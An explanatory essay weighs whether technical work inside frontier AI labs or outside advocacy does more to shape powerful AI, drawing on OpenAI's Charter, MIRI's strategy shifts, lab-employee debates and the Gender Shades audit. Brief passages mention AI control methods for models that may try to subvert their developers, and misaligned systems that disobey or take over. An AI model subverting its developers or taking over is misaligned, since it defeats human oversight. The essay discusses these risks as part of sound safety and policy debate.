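# Whether working inside the AI field shapes powerful AI more than advocacy and conferences

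## What are the two routes, and where did the disagreement come from?

People who expect artificial intelligence to become very powerful, and who want that to turn out well, disagree about where a person's effort makes a difference. Some think that only the people who build the systems can steer them, so anyone who wants influence should do technical work. Others think that builders follow the rules and expectations around them, which change through public argument, meetings and campaigns. The best-known statement of the first view is in the Charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in 2018. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society,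 because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient."

That claim is weaker than "engineers matter more than campaigners", because advocacy can be insufficient and still be useful. In the same document, OpenAI promised to cooperate with policy institutions and to share research on policy and standards. But the claim is stronger in one respect, since OpenAI said it needed to lead in capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems able to do more. The Charter has a separate heading for safety research, which is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to find out when they do not. So a person could agree that advocates need technical people behind them and still doubt that those people have to lead in capabilities. OpenAI also said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start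 helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The Charter gives no argument for the sentence. OpenAI offered something like one in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which described releasing successively more powerful systems, with time to learn from each, as the best way to bring AGI about carefully, an approach open only to organisations with systems to release.

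On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles under the name of its chief executive, Sam Altman: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) left out the Charter's remark about advocacy and its promise to stop and assist a rival. It mentions AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter. Altman's closest statement to the remark about advocacy has the opposite emphasis. He wrote that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and wanted democratic processes, not just AI labs, to settle the key decisions. He also said that technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) would continue.

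OpenAI has not retracted the Charter, which was still on its website in August 2026. But OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide for its public policy agenda that June. This is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its mind, because a company that already trains some of the most capable models no longer has to argue that it should. On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", though they wrote the post mainly to ask for limits on how far AI may surpass people.

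### Inside and outside

People on the inside route try to shape AI by doing technical work in the field, above all at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. People on the outside route try to shape it through advocacy, public argument, conferences, letters or campaigns. The inside route includes technical work done outside companies, of which there is a fair amount. For example, it includes a university mathematician who proves something about how a self-modifying program could stay trustworthy, even though she can't delay a training run, which a lab employee conceivably could.

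People move between the two routes. Paul Christiano did mathematical safety research with a small nonprofit in 2012 and 2013, and on 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival lab Anthropic, argued with the same small nonprofit about its strategy in 2013, and in late 2026 he was proposing legislation. Companies also take both routes at once. In its September 2026 post *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI campaigned for international standards and also said that building an automated AI researcher was part of its first goal.

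### Five things a person might shape

Some of the quarrel probably comes from people meaning different things by "shaping AI". There are at least five.

One is the pace of development. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and complained that the pause hurt it competitively, according to A News's *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new models by six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data.

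Another is the technical approach, meaning what kind of system people build and whether they design it for safety from the start or add safety later. This can matter a great deal and is very hard to change once an industry has settled on a method.

The safety of a particular model is a smaller and more manageable target. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that it expects to raise a model's abilities noticeably. A safety case is an explicit argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead. Free Press Journal reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that this adds to the reviews the company already did before releasing a model.

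The same model can be used to draft letters or to do military work, so choosing its customers is a separate decision from designing it. OpenAI drew criticism for a deal with the Pentagon, and The Decoder, in *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, interpreted the company's 2026 principles as partly an indirect response to that criticism.

The fifth and last item on this list is the rules made by legislatures, regulators and courts. In late 2026, Amodei proposed using such rules to change the pace of frontier development, which is part of the first item.

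Success at one of these can leave the others unchanged. An engineer who gets a model to refuse dangerous requests has made that model safer but has not slowed the field down, and she may have sped it up if the release was waiting on her fix. A campaigner who wins a law may bind companies the engineer never worked for, without changing any training code. So when somebody says that insiders or advocates "have had no influence", it helps to ask which of the five they mean.

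It also helps to consider the counterfactual effect of a person or an action, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Christiano's appointment is a small example. It came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices, and *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the company, called it something close to a public-relations move. But OpenAI had already agreed with California's attorney general to add a director of that kind by late October 2026, so the uproar could have changed little more than who was appointed and when. The pauses are harder to judge. OpenAI cited safety and security work, while TechCrunch linked its pause to a string of security incidents. Anthropic said it had decided on its own delay independently of any such incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*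 (2026), which relayed the same TechCrunch report. People outside the two companies can't easily tell what they would have done in a quieter year.

A norm is a shared expectation about what a responsible developer does, whether or not a law requires it. OpenAI tried to start one in the November post. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and called on the other leading developers to make the same commitment. This is so far a proposal, and it will become a norm if the labs come to expect it of each other and a lab that ignores it loses reputation, staff or customers.

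The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and objecting while staying in it "voice". A researcher who tells her managers that a model isn't ready for release, and stays in her job, is using voice. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent systems, chose exit when he resigned over safety in May 2024. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that he would "continue to contribute to the mission from outside", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

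### The institute that chose both ways

The disagreement is older than OpenAI, which was founded in 2015. Christiano worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Amodei argued with it. MIRI has changed its position on the two routes twice and published its reasons each time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation, then known as the Singularity Institute, in 2000, at first to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would come with better morals, but he dropped that assumption within a few years, and the organisation turned to making such AI safe. For its first four years it consisted of Yudkowsky doing research. From 2006 until early 2013 most of its effort went into outreach, including an annual conference called the Singularity Summit.

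By April 2013 Singularity University had acquired the Summit, though MIRI still put limited effort into helping produce it. A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over MIRI's training courses in clear thinking, which left research as MIRI's main work. MIRI (2013) explained that it was cutting back on outreach because it was not clear that more of it would add much, and because groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

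Within research, MIRI chose the mathematics of what it called Friendly AI, a self-improving AI that keeps humane values as it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the theory, so MIRI thought it had an advantage there. Good strategy research was hard to buy because few people could do it, whereas any mathematician with the right background could work on a clearly stated problem without first sharing MIRI's worries. MIRI's example was Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, who had commented on a draft of one of its results within hours of the draft appearing on MIRI's blog.

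MIRI thought that enough outreach had been done for the moment and that others could do the next piece better. It did not claim that outreach fails. Yudkowsky gave a blunter reason in October 2013, when he and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, met Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Amodei, who were sceptical of their strategy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is the transcript. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope of making a careless AGI project's system safe by handing over results decades later, because the project would have to have been careful from the start. He wanted a community of people who do research, rather than people who try to influence others.

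Steinhardt's reply contains the most useful point in the conversation, which is arguably the crux.

He described a sliding scale. The more technical work people do on safety, the later they can add safety to a system during its development. If safety has to go in from the first day, people need to do less technical work, but "at the cost of much more outreach", because somebody must persuade the builders to start again on a different plan. On this view, the value of advocacy depends partly on how late safety can be added.

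Amodei pressed the same point by asking whether, if Google built a general visual system out of statistical learning and nobody fully understood its inner workings, it would already be unsafe to use as a component. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to include it, so long as it only formed beliefs and did not choose actions or rewrite the larger system. His concern was the overall architecture, which he thought nobody could make friendly afterwards. Muehlhauser guessed that the easiest way to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning". If he was right, nobody would use a theory of safe design from the ground up unless someone persuaded the builders to adopt it, and MIRI had just cut back on outreach.

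MIRI's first year of research went reasonably well by its own account. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser counted five workshops with 35 researchers, and judged that the institute had published about as much Friendly AI research that year as in the previous twelve. He called this a subjective impression, and an unsurprising one, since MIRI had never before focused on publishing such research. But the workshops had led to less independent work by other people than he had hoped, and top researchers often complained that MIRI's papers were too informal or unclear to be worth their effort.

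A more engineering-heavy programme followed in 2017. By the end of 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, had concluded that it had largely failed.

MIRI made the second change public in 2024, after a year of moving towards it, by putting policy, communications and technical governance research above technical alignment research (MIRI, 2024). Harlan Stewart, of its communications team, explained in the April newsletter that MIRI had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier development for a very long while. It had become more hopeful because of how its arguments were received in 2023. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House briefing, and the US Senate's majority leader invited MIRI's new chief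 executive, Malo Bourgon, to a forum on catastrophic risk. Its arguments were getting attention, but no government had agreed to halt anything. MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

MIRI based its 2013 decision on what other people were already doing and what it could do better, but its 2024 decision on how many years were left and whether governments would listen. It kept technical staff, and its new governance team was to advise policymakers and study the technical side of regulation, including weaknesses in the safety policies that companies had written for themselves.

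One MIRI staff member dissented in writing, arguing that research was still the institute's greater advantage over the medium term. This person also argued that, over the next one to three years, there was more to gain from persuading decision-makers at the labs and building agreement among researchers about the risks than from hoping for much regulation.

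## Why might technical work inside a company do more than advocacy?

MIRI's dissenting employee wanted to persuade decision-makers at the labs. People who favour the inside route would rather work alongside those decision-makers or become decision-makers themselves. They think this could work in four ways. Developers copy safety methods that work well. Staff have the best models, computing power and data. They are also present when managers decide what to build and release. And a lab that cares about safety can put pressure on its rivals to match it. None of this requires a legislature to act, which is a large part of the appeal.

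### How an employee could have an effect

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a technical method that spread without anyone campaigning for it. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Many researchers consider this an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell, so developers adopted it. Critics of safety work at labs cite the same example, because better products bring in money for more capabilities research.

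A method can spread this way wherever it starts. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, pioneered AI control, a way of getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its developers, and labs later took it up. But an outside inventor needs someone at a lab to read the work, like it and build it into a model. An employee has managers whose job includes making the case for the work to the people in charge. This shorter path matters more if powerful AI is only a few years away.

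Working inside a company helps most with research on the newest models. Employees can test a model for dangerous abilities before its public release, or build deliberately flawed models to test safety techniques on. They can also run more small experiments, though an engineer who had worked at Microsoft recalled teams there with the equivalent of about two V100 graphics chips, less than a student can rent. Two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo Research, also evaluate frontier models for dangerous abilities, and they are freer than employees to say publicly that a company's release was a mistake. Highly theoretical work needs hardly any access to models or computing power.

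An employee can also object before the company has decided, when changing course is still easier. Some employees write the rules, for example a frontier safety policy, which sets out the safeguards the company must have in place for particular dangerous capabilities. How much this matters depends on the employee's seniority and the size of the company. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought in 2016 that safety-minded people should join OpenAI, because a small company's standards and culture could still change. By the time she wrote *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025), she thought it crazy to expect one recruit to influence a company of a thousand people with investors to satisfy. She may well be right about a new engineer, but her argument applies less clearly to the person who drafts the safety policy.

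The fourth mechanism is Anthropic's justification for existing. Its founders left OpenAI to start a rival lab, and they hope to set off what they call a race to the top. If one lab adopts a safeguard and keeps its customers, its rivals can no longer call the safeguard impractical. Their staff and customers may also start asking why they don't have it, so they adopt it too. The usual example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, the frontier safety policy that Anthropic created in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies over the following year. Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced them, although they may have been planning something similar anyway, and it is easier to copy a policy document than a decision to delay.

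A lab that makes this argument commits itself to capabilities research, as OpenAI did in its Charter. Here the reason is that rivals feel little pressure from a lab with weak products. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, pointed out in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) that Anthropic had pitched investors a model ten times more capable. The pressure can also lower standards, because when the most careful lab relaxes a rule, its rivals have an excuse to do the same.

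### One philosopher's reasons

Joe Carlsmith, who studied philosophy, spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led a team investigating how AI might transform or endanger the world. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the written description of how its model, Claude, should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he thought the job might be the best way for him to help, that his background suited it unusually well, and that he would learn how frontier development works after years of writing about it from a distance.

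Carlsmith himself raised the objection that the written description, which was his job, matters only if Claude follows it. Many people expect most of the catastrophic risk from misalignment to come from systems that disobey, and building a model that obeys an instruction not to take over the world may be much harder than writing the instruction. He gave this argument some weight but took the job anyway. So a person can work inside a lab without working on the main problem.

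He joined Anthropic despite a dark view of the industry. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that this technology destroys humanity's future, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He still guesses that the world is better with Anthropic than without it, because frontier companies can do some useful things that others can't, though he is less sure of this than he would like. Even if Anthropic did more harm than good, he would judge the job by what his own presence added.

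Carlsmith thinks employees of AI companies can help hold AI development back by showing how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. Some people think this restraint should be the priority, and that outsiders should pursue it because the companies will resist. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he also thinks somebody has to use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe.

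### Speeding up the race

Nearly every job at a frontier lab, from training models to bringing in investors, helps the lab build more capable systems sooner, which leaves everyone else less time to reduce the risks. People who advise engineers never to work at a lab usually begin with this argument. They apply it to most safety jobs too, because they think a lab will use safety research to advance capabilities wherever it can, or to excuse further scaling.

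How much technical work shapes powerful AI probably varies a lot with the kind of work. Scaling up the next model seems to contribute most. Building applications on a finished model contributes less directly, though good products attract investment.

Defenders of lab work also reply that slowing down now could make progress more abrupt later. If developers hold back while chips pile up, a later project could use them all at once. Ellen objected that the supply of chips depends on the labs' own purchases, which were large enough to cause shortages. If the labs bought fewer, Nvidia would have less reason to expand production. That seems right, but we don't know how many chips other buyers would have wanted.

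In an online argument about lab jobs, one person said that a researcher who raised a lab's chance of building safe superintelligence from 20% to 20.01% would have accomplished something incredible. The other asked what would be lost if nonprofit researchers, given enough time, had an 80% chance of solving the problem themselves. If the two efforts are independent and success at either is enough, the researcher's extra 0.01 percentage points matter only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so she raises the overall chance of success by 0.002 points. If her work also speeds up the race and lowers the nonprofits' chance by 0.0025 points, that loss matters in the 80% of cases where the lab fails. This lowers the overall chance by 0.002 points, which cancels her contribution.

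So a loss a quarter the size of the gain is enough to cancel it. But this depends heavily on the 80%. If the nonprofits had only a 20% chance, the loss would have to be as large as the gain. The first debater thought the probabilities needed to make lab work harmful were unrealistic, and many people who fear AI would give the nonprofits much less than an 80% chance.

### Would somebody else have done it?

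Replaceability is how much of a person's work someone else would have done in the same job. Lab employees sometimes use it as a fairly weak excuse, saying that they do no harm by taking a job somebody else would have taken. But the company chose them because it thought they would do the work better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, in which case one more person means more work done in total.

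Anyone who excuses the harm their job does by saying that someone else would take it has to discount the job's benefits for the same reason. Many more people want to join safety teams at frontier labs than the labs can hire, so the runner-up for a safety job may be nearly as good as the person hired.

One defender of lab jobs, replying to Ellen, argued that if a safety-minded candidate declined a job, the person hired instead would probably be less skilled and less concerned about safety. He thought that hiring someone worried about safety had some value whatever the work, because an organisation's beliefs shift with the people in it. He included capabilities jobs, since managers can dismiss a safety specialist's warning more easily than an engineer's. Ellen would rather see less talented people join the labs, and wanted safety-minded people to refuse the jobs together as a public signal.

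Elmore expected that almost nothing would change at the labs if all the safety-minded staff left. One reader asked her why the companies then paid them so much. Another suggested that they may do little to make a company more careful but still help it build products that sell. If so, that would be the worst case for working inside a company, because these employees would be hard to replace as contributors to the AI race even though other people could easily do their safety research.

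### Lending a company a good name

A company can also point to its safety researchers to look serious about safety, which Ellen argued helps it recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and market its products. He directed much of this argument at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good and recommends jobs on a public board. 80,000 Hours described the listings as handpicked, and they included lab jobs in product engineering and IT support.

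80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs Ellen had complained about, but it disagreed with him overall. It replied that working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. Its published advice was more cautious, telling people to take an enormous amount of care before joining an organisation that might do great harm, and saying that the right choice would depend on the person and the role. Ellen complained that many visitors would click straight through to the application without reading this advice, and he suggested putting a warning next to the button.

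Researchers can also benefit from the company's reputation. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought a safety and security paper from Google DeepMind would have had much less effect on public discussion if an unaffiliated group had written it. He was disagreeing with Elmore, who considered that kind of paper toothless.

Carlsmith tried to limit the problem by explaining how far his choice to work at Anthropic was an endorsement. He felt better about the company's attitude to safety than about some competitors', but he was more worried about misalignment than he thought was typical there, and he thought he might have pushed harder for regulation than the company did. This helps people who read his post, but most of Anthropic's customers presumably won't read it.

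### Changed minds and kept silences

Elmore's main charge is that companies influence their employees, rather than the reverse. One of her readers gave a reason to take this seriously. Almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them, but across a group the two totals must be equal, so many people must be wrong. As precautions, he suggested living well below the salary, keeping friends outside the company, and committing publicly in advance to what would make you leave.

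Carlsmith took these kinds of precautions. He had published many of his core views before joining, and planned to stay in touch with people who saw AI differently. He and Anthropic also agreed that he could write freely about AI, except about his own work there. If this arrangement stopped him from writing as much as he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

He did accept shares in the company, at least for now. An employee with shares loses money if she concludes that a model is too dangerous to sell. Another Anthropic employee wrote that they had hardly ever thought about this loss when arguing for something commercially costly, and someone pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee thought that colleagues, a high-status job and having inside information were much larger sources of bias, which is plausible but not very reassuring.

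An employee can also keep her own opinion and stop voicing it. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, saw this happen to officials who doubted the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) called it the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most important asset was his effectiveness, a hard-to-define mix of training, style and connections, and the worst thing colleagues could whisper about him was that he was beginning to lose it. Arguing with the president about the war put that effectiveness at risk, so doubters gave way on one issue to be effective on later ones.

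But the same reasoning applies to the later issues, and to resignation, since an official who leaves gives up even a small chance of preventing something bad. Someone can make a sensible decision every time and never use the influence he has been saving.

Officials who did speak up could be just as harmless to the policy. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. Colleagues encouraged George Ball, an undersecretary of state, to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and periodically asked him to make his case. He presumably felt he had fought for what was right, they felt they had given the other side a full hearing, and the war continued to escalate. Superiors also assigned doubters to soothe the war's critics, because doubters could do it best. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three-quarters of his working days on this. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet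 called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title. Ellen says safety researchers do something very similar for labs.

Albert Hirschman wanted to explain the same failure to resign. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970), he argued that leaving an organization often undercuts efforts to change it by objecting from within, and that loyalty is useful because it delays leaving and gives objections time to work. This is roughly the case for staying at a lab, but it holds only if people use the time to object, and many of Thomson's officials didn't.

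Thomson allowed that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had gone or kept quiet, and he didn't conclude that Ball should have left earlier. The comparison with a lab is also imperfect, because somebody good enough for a frontier lab can usually find research work elsewhere, though for less money. Thomson noted that American officials had no parliamentary back benches to retreat to.

The trap probably applies most clearly to people who take lab jobs to raise the alarm one day. An employee who speaks out tends to lose her access to sensitive work, so she gets one attempt and has a reason to wait for better evidence. In the discussion with Ellen, the defender of lab jobs said nobody had blown the whistle because the models weren't dangerous yet. Ellen wanted people to speak up long before that point, while the companies had less market and political power.

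### A comparison with invented numbers

Some arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Every number in this example is invented, and a "unit" is an arbitrary amount of risk reduction.

In a hypothetical example, a safety researcher takes a lab job and produces 1.0 unit of work. The lab's next choice would have produced 0.8, so hiring her adds 0.2. The lab deploys half of her work, so her contribution is 0.1 if every frontier lab copies it, or 0.033 if it stays in her lab and that lab accounts for a third of frontier AI. An advocate whom nobody would have replaced has a 2% chance of winning a rule worth 5 units, so his expected contribution is 0.1, the same as hers if every frontier lab copies her work.

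Now suppose that the researcher speeds up the race, causing 0.02 units more harm than the next choice would have. Her total drops to 0.08 if every lab copies her work and 0.013 if not, and the advocate moves ahead. Each later row of the table changes one further number and keeps the extra harm at 0.02 unless otherwise noted.

| Assumption (all invented) | Researcher, every lab copies | Researcher, one lab only | Advocate |
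|---|---|---|---|
| No cost for speeding up the race | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Cost of 0.02 | 0.080 | 0.013 | 0.100 |
| Cost of 0.05 | 0.050 | −0.017 | 0.100 |
| Next-best hire produces 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.047 | 0.100 |
| Advocate's chance is 1% | 0.080 | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| Advocate's chance is 0.2% | 0.080 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Another advocate would have had a 1.5% chance | 0.080 | 0.013 | 0.025 |

If every lab copies the researcher's work, small changes in the assumptions reverse whether she or the advocate does more. The researcher does more if the advocate's chance of success is below 1.6%, or if the next-best hire is much worse than she is. If the work stays in one lab, the advocate's chance has to be below about 0.27% for the researcher to do more. If taking the job has a downside of 0.05, she does more harm than good by taking it.

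The advocate's 2% chance of winning a rule is the hardest input to defend, because nobody can reliably tell it from a 0.2% chance. Elmore and Cotton-Barratt disagree about roughly this probability. Elmore thinks that solving alignment isn't achievable but international coordination is, since countries have signed non-proliferation treaties before. Cotton-Barratt thinks that getting people to pause AI research would be harder than any past non-proliferation treaty, because AI is worth so much money. The calculation easily favours the advocate on Elmore's guesses, but could favour the researcher on Cotton-Barratt's.

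The sum also assumes that the two people are competitors, which they may not be. A rule that made every lab use the researcher's method would move her from the one-lab column to the other column and triple the value of what the labs deploy. Someone would have to invent the method before a rule could require it.

### How many advocates are there?

The example assumes that nobody would have replaced the advocate. A count of people working on AI governance (the laws and institutions that might control AI) in the United States is relevant to this assumption. An advocate compiled the count from organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages, and found the full-time equivalent of 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates. That is 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the compiler was confident that the true ratio was between 3 and 4.

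The compiler used job titles to count researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates, and split managers' time between the two groups. Some researchers also talk to policymakers. If every researcher spent a tenth of their time on this, and was half as effective as a professional advocate, there would still be almost three researchers per advocate.

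The count excludes everyone who works on technical alignment, so it can't show how lab researchers compare in number with advocates. It also excludes conference organisers, even though they belong to the outside route. The compiler left out the ten staff of their own advocacy group because the group was running out of money. They also didn't publish the list of names, so anyone checking the count would have to repeat it.

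The compiler concluded that many governance researchers should become advocates, comparing researchers to surveyors and advocates to builders. A surveyor is very useful to a crew of a thousand, but in a crew of two, both people should be building. This argument makes sense if researchers already know what governments should do and only have to convince them, but less sense if they are still unsure which rules would work.

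Advocates may be few because good ones are rare or because there is too little money to pay them, so their low number doesn't show that each one is hard to replace. Most of the field's institutional donors had turned down the compiler's own group, which suggests that money was at least part of the problem.

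## How can public discussion change what engineers do?

Even without a new law, public discussion can change what an engineer's managers, colleagues and customers expect of her, and she responds to those expectations. The arithmetic above left this out because it counted an advocate as successful only if they won a binding rule. Political scientists have studied how public discussion affects governments, and some of their findings seem to carry over to companies. Researchers have also measured what happened after public discussion in two AI cases.

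### The three stages of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divided the life of an international norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation.

During emergence, a few people with strong views about proper behaviour try to persuade everyone else. Finnemore and Sikkink called them norm entrepreneurs. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. Armies could treat captured medical staff as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to convince commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. What norm entrepreneurs do is hard to explain without mentioning empathy, altruism or belief in the idea. They need an organisation to work from, and they often have to name a problem before anyone else sees it as one.

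A cascade begins once a critical mass of governments has accepted the norm. After that, governments mostly copy one another because they want to look legitimate, fit in and think well of themselves. Campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote, all under strong pressure from campaigners at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including some without such pressure.

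People have internalised a norm when they stop arguing about it and follow it out of habit. Much of this happens through professional training, where doctors and lawyers learn their profession's values along with its techniques. An engineer who learned in her first course to test a model on different groups of people might do it for the rest of her career without hearing of the campaign that put it on the syllabus.

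Many norms never reach a cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink couldn't predict which ones would, but they suggested that a cascade rarely happens before about a third of states have accepted the norm, and that some states matter more than others. By May 1997, 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and by December, 124 did. Britain and France, which both produced mines, began supporting the ban in the middle of that year. Support from a country that neither made nor used mines would not have been as critical. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join.

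There are so few frontier labs that a third of them might be two companies, so it makes little sense to look for a precise tipping point. The idea of critical members applies better. A firm that trains no frontier models would give up nothing by making the promise OpenAI wants from other developers, to keep superintelligence under human control. And if one careless lab is enough to cause a catastrophe, a single lab's refusal could matter far more than the United States' refusal to join the land mine ban.

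### When experts persuade governments

Some norm entrepreneurs have an advantage because they know the subject better than the people they want to persuade. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. The strategists and weapons scientists who influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences are a standard example. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) asked whether AI researchers and the campaigners around them also form an epistemic community. It took from the political scientist Mai'a Cross five conditions under which such a community tends to be persuasive.

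For experts to influence policy, the issue has to be prominent, and uncertain enough that decision-makers want advice. The experts need access to those decision-makers and some understanding of what they want. The topic should involve technical systems and have respected numbers to argue from, and the experts' goals should fit institutions' existing norms. Cross calls this policy field coherence. It helps if the experts get involved early, or while specialists are still handling the question. They must also be credible, and more united than their opponents.

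Belfield thought that all five conditions favoured AI researchers at the time, except that there were no casualty figures for autonomous weapons because armies hadn't used them yet. He expected the researchers to keep their access. But he expected the subject to become less novel and the terms of the debate to become harder to change, so the researchers' opportunity for influence might shrink, though probably not disappear. He was unsure whether they would stay united.

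By October 2025, AI researchers were divided about which harms to work on. In CNTR's *We Can’t Lose Focus!* (2025), a researcher from a Brown University centre on responsible technology described a talk at the Conference on Language Modeling in Montreal. The speaker asked people to raise a hand if they thought AI would not replace all the important economic aspects of society, and only the researcher raised a hand. The rest of the talk was about governing the world after AGI. The researcher worried that research on future catastrophes was crowding out work on harms already happening, such as police departments using biased models.

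This is one person's account of one room, and people keep their hands down for many reasons. But if the split is real, it matters for Cross's last condition. A government that consults both camps will get two lists of priorities from people with similar credentials, and a company can pick whichever list is cheaper to satisfy.

### Routes into a company

Public disapproval affects a model only if it reaches someone who decides how to build it. It can reach them through the people a company wants to hire. Belfield thought that AI researchers had succeeded in influencing their employers partly because researchers were scarce and companies were competing for them. If so, a company that researchers find distasteful probably has to pay more or settle for weaker candidates.

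Public discussion can also influence labs through their customers. Belfield argued that large technology companies are more sensitive to public opinion than many other firms because they generally sell to consumers rather than businesses. This argument applies better to a lab that sells chatbot subscriptions than to one that earns most of its money by selling other companies access to its models, though complaints from those companies' own customers could also put pressure on the lab.

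Investors mostly pass on pressure that starts elsewhere. A fund with shares in a lab may not care about a norm, but it will care if breaking the norm makes hiring expensive, loses a big customer or brings a lawsuit. Regulators and legislators can write the norm into law, and they can make a company nervous long before that by holding hearings.

A norm can also work through an employee's conscience, without anyone threatening them. An engineer who has come to believe that releasing an untested model is wrong may object to the release, or she may simply run the tests. Outsiders rarely hear about it when she just runs the tests, so it is hard to know how often this happens. The norm's effect also depends on her having some say in the decision and using it, which many of Thomson's Vietnam officials didn't.

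### An audit that named companies

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is male or female. They tested products from Microsoft and IBM, and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. Some widely used collections of face photographs were more than three-quarters male, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, in which 44.6% of the faces were female and 46.4% had darker skin. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women.

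They published the study in a way that resembled how security researchers report a software flaw. In December 2017 they sent the companies the paper with the company names removed, giving each time to respond. The *New York Times* covered the study on 9 February 2018, and the published version named all three companies. Two weeks later, Buolamwini presented it at an academic conference alongside updated results from IBM. Because the audit named several competitors at once, a company that fixed its product would make the others look worse. This pressure resembles Anthropic's race to the top, but nobody had to sell a competing product to create it.

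*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) checked whether the companies had improved. It repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies missing from the first audit, Amazon and Kairos. Nobody had given any company the benchmark in the meantime, so none could have trained its software on the test photographs.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
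|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions. Their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while their error rates on lighter-skinned men, already very low, hardly changed. Microsoft cut the gap between its best and worst groups from 20.8 points to 1.5, and Face++ cut its gap from 33.7 to 3.6. IBM only halved its gap, from 34.4 to 16.7. Amazon still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos 22.5%.

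IBM took 66 days to release its new version, Microsoft took 189, and Face++ took 190. Microsoft and Face++ might have been watching each other, or the similar timing might be a coincidence.

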